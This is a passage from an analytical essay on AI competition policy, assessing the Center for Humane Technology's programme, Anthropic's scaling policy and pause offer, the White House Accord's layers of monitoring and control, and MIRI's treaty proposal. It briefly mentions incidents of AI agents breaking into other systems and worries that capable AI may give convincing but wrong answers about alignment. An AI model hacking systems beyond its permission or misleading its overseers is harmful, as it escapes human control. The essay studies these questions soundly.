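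His analysis also suggests that relying on liability is risky. He expected the main problem to be that developers couldn't pay. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20 billion bill but several start-ups probably couldn't, though some of those start-ups are now worth far more. He thought that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident, because both believe that they are competing to decide humanity's future. Harris's remark about lawsuits and the prize implies the same.

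The Center could answer that this describes lawsuits under today's unsettled law, and that a clear duty of care would cost developers much more. That is fair, but whether the measure works then depends on the size of the expected damages, and the Center gives no estimate of that in its guide.

Insurance would not fully close the gap. With $20 billion of cover, the insurer has no reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion, so the premium in the example reflects 0.2% of the expected harm. Nobody has claims data for a loss of control, so Trout looks to nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks to see how insurers price rare disasters. He also considers the objections that insurers would lobby for their own interests and that legislators might treat a mandate as a substitute for regulation. He works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a stake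 in the answer, though the company didn't fund the research. A mandate is still a plausible remedy for disasters that would ruin a start-up but not its insurer. The Center doesn't ask for one in its legislative guide.

### Does clarity make coordination rational?

Harris makes a bolder claim about the first half of the theory of change when he says that if everyone knows that everyone knows the present path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate on another. Game theorists call this condition common knowledge, meaning that each person knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

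The claim is false in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if Alder and Birch both knew all the payoffs, and each knew that the other knew them, racing would still be the best move for each.

The claim is stronger in a stag hunt, where Alder can infer from common knowledge of the danger that Birch would like to cooperate. But Alder can't be sure that Birch will, and a cautious player might race just in case. Alder would still need some way to check.

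Clarity could still change which game Alder and Birch are in. If a campaign persuaded them to expect a loss of 2.5 points each instead of 1, the dilemma would become a stag hunt, although Alder would have to be 80% sure that Birch would go carefully before doing so itself. Clarity may therefore help most with governments whose leaders dismiss the warnings.

The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies is a fair test of whether clarity is enough on its own. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes the signatories to believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be seriously dangerous. Most signed by name, so each could see that the others recognised the danger. It is hard to imagine a better-informed group, yet their employers kept competing. Either awareness isn't enough, or it hasn't reached the few people who decide.

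Trust seems at least as scarce as clarity. An essay on the MIT website of Rafael Reif, the university's former president, attributes the absence of talks between Washington and Beijing to a lack of trust. Those talks have since begun, and the Institute for Progress wants the United States to use them to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Even the test ban and the Montreal Protocol, Harris's examples of what clarity can do, depended on detecting cheating.

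In both games, clarity can also lead to restraint through voters, who aren't competing to build AI. If enough of them understand the race, they can elect people who will impose a common rule. Harris says much the same on the podcast, where he calls for laws because they bind everyone who fears losing to a less careful rival. This is a much better argument than the one about rational coordination, and it means the case for the Center's public campaigns depends on which laws they lead to.

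### What the sixth principle proposes

Only the principle on international limits is directed mainly at rivalry between states. The Roadmap's summary of it calls for international collaboration to calm the race and provide adequate safeguards. The Center's page for *The AI Doc* says "Governments must coordinate now". Neither version specifies what governments should limit, which of them would have to agree, or who would check, so neither can be judged by the two questions the speaker asks of any treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The questions are whether the treaty would prevent what people fear and whether each side could verify it.

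Little of the Center's published policy work serves this principle. Its four core interventions are liability, a ban on humanising AI, personal protections and whistleblower protections. The legislative guide's five priorities are all domestic, partly because it is meant for American legislators, who don't negotiate treaties. But Congress does hold hearings on treaties and could fund research on verification. The podcast about the Roadmap covered four of the seven principles in detail, and international limits weren't among them. For a more recent report, *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, the Center brought together experts in law, technology and philosophy to consider what AI is doing to the most intimate parts of people's lives.

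The Center is among the organisations that endorsed a stronger demand, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, which also appears on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Such a prohibition would remove the prize for everyone it bound, but the clause includes no way to bind China.

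### Small wins

Carlton defends the Center's approach by comparing small wins to snowballs that can start an avalanche. At its strongest, the argument is that no government will agree to limit superintelligence while it can't hold a company responsible for a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself. Such cases are easy to understand, and the company's conduct is hard to defend. They establish that AI is a product, that its makers owe a duty of care and that somebody should test it before release, and the same law can later apply to greater dangers. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the declaration, makes a similar argument. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he thinks child safety is the most likely way to win compulsory testing before release, which could then expand to broader risks.

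The lawsuits have had results. The Center supported the case brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let claims about defective design go ahead. Later that year Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. The lawsuit, together with public anger, helped to change a product within about a year. But a settlement creates no precedent and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so whether a chatbot's words are protected speech is still an open question.

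Concern for child safety may also have saved the states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 the industry supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise version but abandoned it because it might have prevented states from protecting children, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Within months, California had passed one law on the most capable models and another on companion chatbots. This is the best evidence for the snowball, because the law on the most capable models might not have survived without senators who were thinking about children.

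People whose first concern is children's safety also go on to ask for broader measures. In September 2026, Prince Harry called for an urgent slowdown of all AI development (Tanno, 2026, *Prince Harry calls AI the 'ultimate sycophant,' urging swift slowdown*). The founder of Google's trust and safety team did the same that week (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media*). Parents' groups signed the declaration alongside teachers, actors, evangelical Christians and the campaign group Pause AI.

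It is less clear that the public needs persuading. In polling for the declaration, published by the Future of Life Institute, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, more than the 77% who agreed that companies must not exploit children. A poll doesn't measure what people will vote on, though, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a November note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists children's use of chatbots among the AI issues on which candidates of both parties campaigned. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the same month by the newsletter Transformer, judges that AI decided few races but that strong legislation is now much more likely.

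A more serious weakness is that even a long series of victories on chatbot bills would be little evidence that the Center could win a limit on the speed of AI research. Companies often warn that state laws will help China win the AI race. Carlton replies that most of the bills concern things like chatbots, and that she would like someone to explain how a chatbot helps in that race. She is right, and such bills can pass because they avoid the obstacle that rivalry between countries creates for regulation. A limit on the speed of AI research would face that obstacle directly.

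The laws on dangerous models have so far been modest too. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

The Center's approach may also take too long. Harris is encouraged by the example of social media. He and Raskin were talking in 2013 about a trial like those of the tobacco companies, and social media companies now face thousands of lawsuits. But that took 13 years, more than eight times as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario. Carlton thinks the response to AI will be faster because people have understood the harms sooner, and the Character.AI case supports her. But governments have responded to social media largely by keeping children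 off it, which leaves the business model in place for everybody else. If they respond to AI in the same way, the Center may win protection for children while the race goes on.

### Verdicts on the Center's interventions

| Intervention | Verdict | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability and a duty of care** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Potentially large for accidents a company can pay for, slight for global catastrophe |
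| **Compulsory tests, audits and whistleblower protection** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Moderate, and limited to developers that sell in the country |
| **Taxes that favour human work** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Slight at the rates under discussion |
| **Public campaigns for binding laws** | Follows but covers part of the cause | As large as the laws they win |
| **Appeals to developers to coordinate** | Follows in a stag hunt, conflicts with the diagnosis in a prisoner's dilemma | Slight without inspection |
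| **Chatbot lawsuits, design rules and protection for children** | Does not act on the cause but reduces harm | Large for users, indirect for catastrophe |
| **Retraining, privacy and control of one's likeness** | Does not act on the cause but reduces harm | Slight for catastrophe |
| **More public say and independent advice for governments** | Does not act on the cause but reduces harm | Useful mainly for passing other measures |
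| **International limits** | Would follow and could suffice, if there were a proposal | None yet |

The Center also encourages people to switch to competing products. This is harder to classify, because a boycott acts on only part of the cause, and only where customers can see a developer's restraint. On the podcast, Harris described a boycott of OpenAI after Anthropic's dispute with the American government over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and thought that Anthropic's downloads had risen by about 250%. If customers reward restraint on that scale, careful developers don't always lose out. But these customers were reacting to a public dispute. They can't see how much safety effort goes into an unreleased model, and their money went to another company in the same race.

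Little in the Center's programme conflicts with its diagnosis. The larger problem is that it describes a race between companies and states but directs most of its policy work at what American companies do to their customers. It could defend this by pointing to others who are doing the rest. Harris's talk refers readers to ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence and also signed the declaration, so the Center can at least name a partner. To show that its own victories lead towards international limits, it would need to point to a legislator or a group of voters who came to the issue through chatbots and now support a specific agreement. It could also add such an agreement to its next legislative guide, starting with funding for verification research, and see how many of the offices that took its advice on children also take this advice.

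## Testing Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both accept much of the competition account but draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI models because it wants a careful company to be among the leaders. The institute wants governments to stop everyone, including Anthropic, from building more capable models.

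### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how they build it. He thinks a careful company can reduce the total risk by improving how the others behave. This is a useful claim to test because it compares the risk with and without that company.

Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. It also uses competition for staff to influence rivals. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

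The hiring argument is stronger than it may look, because AI researchers can judge a company's precautions much better than customers can, and every developer needs to hire them. Recruitment could therefore reward precautions that sales don't. But Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates mention a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. A rival could also respond to losing recruits by raising salaries instead of improving its precautions.

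Anthropic discusses both market incentives and rivalry between states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks "more acute", which means that competition amplifies them. He is also determined that authoritarian states should not build powerful AI first, so rivalry between states is both a danger in his account and one of his reasons for building AI.

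### The charge that Anthropic adds a competitor

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race.

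Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't in the lead still has some influence, though less. Anthropic could therefore have kept some of its influence while staying a little behind, so it has to justify its speed as well as its existence.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good Anthropic would have to do. In that model, a fourth developer raises the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. To cancel the increase, Anthropic's example would have to cut the total hazard from all four developers by about a sixth. If Anthropic had instead turned a two-developer race into a three-developer race, its example would have to cut the hazard by nearly half. The required cut may be smaller, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and might have sped up that company's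 work if they had stayed.

The best evidence that others follow Anthropic's example is the response to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk first published in 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also says that such frameworks served as a foundation for those laws. But publishing a framework is much easier for a company than slowing down, and nobody has measured how much the frameworks reduce the danger.

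Meanwhile, Anthropic's AI development has been speeding up. The evaluator METR examined internal company data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* had already reported that Claude, the company's AI, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May.

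METR's finding shows that a company calling for slower progress is itself speeding up. It doesn't show that Anthropic made its rivals faster, because METR didn't study what they would have done without Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Redacting it would be a sensible precaution, but would also protect Anthropic's lead.

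### The pledge to stop

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. It removed the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic explained that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models had arrived. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it wanted for later models, such as keeping out the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve.

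Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

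Critics saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think developers' safety commitments are worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The promise never fitted the diagnosis very well, because it was unilateral restraint, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to abandon. Dropping it therefore made Anthropic more consistent. But it also damaged Anthropic's theory of change, because companies that copy a good example can also copy a retreat from it. Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals are much less careful than it is. In Gan's model, where the developers are alike, restraint by one still lowers the risk.

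The new policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| **It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| **All competitors with such models can make that argument** | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
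| **A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| **It is in a close race with a competitor whose precautions are weak** | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, which is the one the competition account describes. Anthropic has made firm promises for cases where it is far ahead or its rivals are careful, when keeping those promises would set it back least.

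These commitments may already matter. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. The error is serious because such reports are a large part of what Anthropic offers in place of the pledge, although METR's outside review did catch it.

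### An offer to pause

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A player in a stag hunt would make the same offer, which fits the diagnosis better than the old pledge did.

The conditions for a pause are hard to meet. Several developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and says, "We don't have that long." By its own account, then, the conditions may never be met.

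Anthropic also says that developers would have an "enormous" incentive to cheat in secret. If so, some of its rivals may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if Anthropic is in a stag hunt. Catching a cheating developer would help only if the other developers could punish it or resume work before it won.

The offer came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares a few days earlier, and Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion. The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a verification system, so it could simply be publicity. However, companies trying to attract investors rarely say they might stop developing their main product.

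Anthropic's actions since then are better evidence. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and Amodei says this work has begun. The evaluators are supposed to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. If every developer accepted such evaluators, each would have a much better idea of whether the others were holding back.

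### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and that prevent them from hacking other systems.
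2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

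The accord might well prevent some accidents. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other systems, companies have their own reasons to want better controls, and a board that receives an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim it didn't know. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, change what a company gains by being first, or make it pay for harm to others, so each company has as much reason to hurry as before. It doesn't bind Chinese developers either.

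Under the accord, the auditors also report to each company's own board. Google's directors would learn whether Google was being careful but not whether OpenAI was, so the audits can't give rivals the confidence they would need to cooperate in a stag hunt. The six companies could improve the accord a good deal by letting the auditors tell every signatory whether the others were keeping their commitments.

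### Could developers lawfully agree to pause?

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

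The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Companies that each decide alone to pause face little risk, since they have made no agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest. Felstead also considers a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers pauses. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

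They couldn't count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, state attorneys general could sue.

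Developers therefore can't safely sign an effective pause agreement under current American law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the legal risk by issuing guidance. Congress could largely remove it by requiring developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The legal risk gives Anthropic a reasonable excuse for not making a pact with its rivals, but it doesn't excuse a company from asking Congress for such a law.

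Anthropic is asking for American laws that would apply to every developer. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the use of AI to build its successors. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to work on the next one. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Common rules like these fit the competition account much better than a voluntary promise does.

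If Anthropic's own diagnosis is right, fear of China will get in the way of such a law, and passing it may also take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold about $81 billion of stock in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). It had told prospective investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

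Shareholders might press Anthropic to move faster, but they can't force it to by voting. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports that a trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects most of the board, and that the founders control just over half of the votes on almost everything else. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of any shares its staff own. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

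The first public test came within two weeks, when Anthropic delayed training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, which the company would use to improve the model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

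Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think a short delay would ruin the company. They may have seen it as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, or been reacting to something else, so we can't tell from one morning's trading how they would respond to a delay of a year.

In Gan's model, a six-week delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. That is a real sacrifice, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try its proposed waiting period on itself, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. The difference gives some idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise alone.

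### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from a more pessimistic view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) says that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. On this view, a monopolist would probably fail too, and competition matters mainly because it prevents people from taking the decades they may need. The paper says that developers who worry about catastrophe are in a collective action problem, and it proposes a treaty to get everyone out of it.

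The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit to train, respectively. People could keep using existing models.

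To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take at least two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the larger collections, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of their work.

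The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in five years what nearly 3,900 do now. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later put the fall at about sixfold a year, which would raise the figure to more than 120,000. A limit on chips alone would soon have to cover ordinary computers.

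The research ban would be much harder to check than the limit on chips. Scher and colleagues note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only familiar methods, since a new one would suggest forbidden research. But a few people could do such research without a large building, and the Soviet Union hid even a vast biological weapons programme.

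The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. They would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The limits would stay until, for example, alignment researchers had several years of success and experts agreed that their methods worked.

Scher and colleagues admit that this would have serious drawbacks. People would give up useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because as few as one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence, which might give them unmatched power.

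The treaty addresses both commercial competition and rivalry between states. While it held, nobody could win the prize, and a state that stopped would have less reason to fear that others were carrying on. But it could also create new dangers. The chips would still exist, so a country that left the treaty could move quickly, and leaders who suspected a secret project might decide to break the treaty first. An attempt to disrupt another country's data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

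METR's finding creates another problem for the treaty, which Scher and colleagues designed to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran existing models, which would be more intrusive. If AI is already responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, it may have reached that point within a year of their proposal.

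### Why would states sign?

The diagnosis predicts that states will refuse, especially the United States, which would have to surrender a lead.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The two powers would then use their influence, access to permitted AI or sanctions to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the strict limits later. The AI hotline that the two governments agreed to in September would suit the early stages, though they didn't set it up for that purpose.

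This is a good answer in principle, because it appeals to leaders' own interests. Scher and colleagues say even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. That fits the earlier threshold for a stag hunt between evenly matched rivals, since most people would say extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good.

But that calculation depends on the danger a leader sees in his own country's AI. A president might think Chinese superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and American superintelligence a 1% chance, because he trusted his own engineers. He would understand the general danger and still want to race. Warnings about AI as a whole may not change his mind. He would need evidence that his own country's developers couldn't control what they were building. The recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a modest example of such evidence.

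### Verdicts on the two organisations

| Intervention | Verdict | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: building and selling leading models** | Conflicts with the diagnosis, because it strengthens the race | Large |
| **Anthropic: publishing safety methods and setting an example** | Follows but covers part of the cause, where staff and customers reward care | Moderate for cheap precautions, unknown for costly ones |
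| **Anthropic: its old pledge to stop alone** | Conflicts with the diagnosis in a prisoner's dilemma | Never tested |
| **Anthropic: its offer to pause with others** | Follows but covers part of the cause | None until others can meet its conditions |
| **Anthropic: embedded evaluators** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Slight alone, large if all developers accept them |
| **Anthropic: delaying its own training** | Does not act on the cause but reduces harm | Slight at six weeks |
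| **Anthropic: campaigning for a legal speed limit** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Large if it passes, and limited mainly by foreign rivals |
| **The White House Accord** | Does not act on the cause but reduces harm | Slight to moderate |
| **The institute: early steps towards a treaty** | Follows but covers part of the cause | Slight at first |
| **The institute: the full treaty** | Follows and could suffice, if leaders come to fear their own AI | Very large, with a low chance of adoption |

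Anthropic's influence on laws and rivals could outweigh the extra competition, so the verdict on its main business doesn't show that the company has done more harm than good. But Anthropic has to show that its influence does outweigh the competition, and a list of good practices isn't enough to show that.

The institute's plan fits its diagnosis much better, but a consistent plan can still fail. If no government signs the treaty, it won't reduce the risk at all, while a modest safety method that Anthropic publishes may still prevent an accident.

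### What separates them

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The institute wants a halt that might last decades, and suspects that even five years could be too short. In the earlier illustration, a race leaves five years for safety work, and the optimist gives a 15% chance that alignment would take between five and fifteen years. If that chance is spread evenly, two extra years cut the optimist's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 17%. The pessimist's estimate falls from 95% to 94%. Amodei's claim therefore makes sense only if alignment is likely to take slightly longer than the race would allow, while the institute's halt makes sense if it is likely to take much longer.

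Amodei argues that a short delay is now worth a lot. He says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to show how dangerous ones might behave, whereas today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". AI can also help with the research. Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

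Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. They suspect that AI weak enough to be safe won't solve it quickly, and that AI capable of solving it may already be too dangerous to trust. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because people could score the agents' answers. They may not be able to tell a good answer about aligning superintelligence from a convincing bad one.

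They also disagree about China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is still right, a slowdown that set American developers back a year would be about twice as long as their lead. Amodei hopes to avoid this by limiting China's access to chips while seeking an agreement with its government. These aims conflict, because a government under tighter restrictions has less reason to trust the country imposing them. The institute's plan avoids this conflict by including China from the start, but the plan cannot proceed without China's consent.

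Some results would count heavily against Anthropic. If its rivals copied its published frameworks but refused embedded evaluators and waiting periods until the law required them, the race to the top would work only for precautions that demand little of a company. If its models became harder to align as they improved, despite the extra staff and time, its belief that it can build AI safely would look wrong. Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. This promise would be much easier to check if he named in advance a test result that would change his mind.

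The institute would be wrong about the need for a long halt if alignment methods developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones, even when outsiders tried hard to break them. It may not accept such evidence, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once AI is so powerful that people couldn't recover from a mistake. But their conditions for ending the halt include a record of success over several years, so they should be able to say what would count as such a record. They would be wrong about politics if leaders publicly accepted that their own AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and still refused to negotiate.

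Anthropic says any credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The institute's draft, published seven months before Anthropic's essay, proposes terms for all three. Anthropic could make its offer far more definite by saying which of those terms it would accept.
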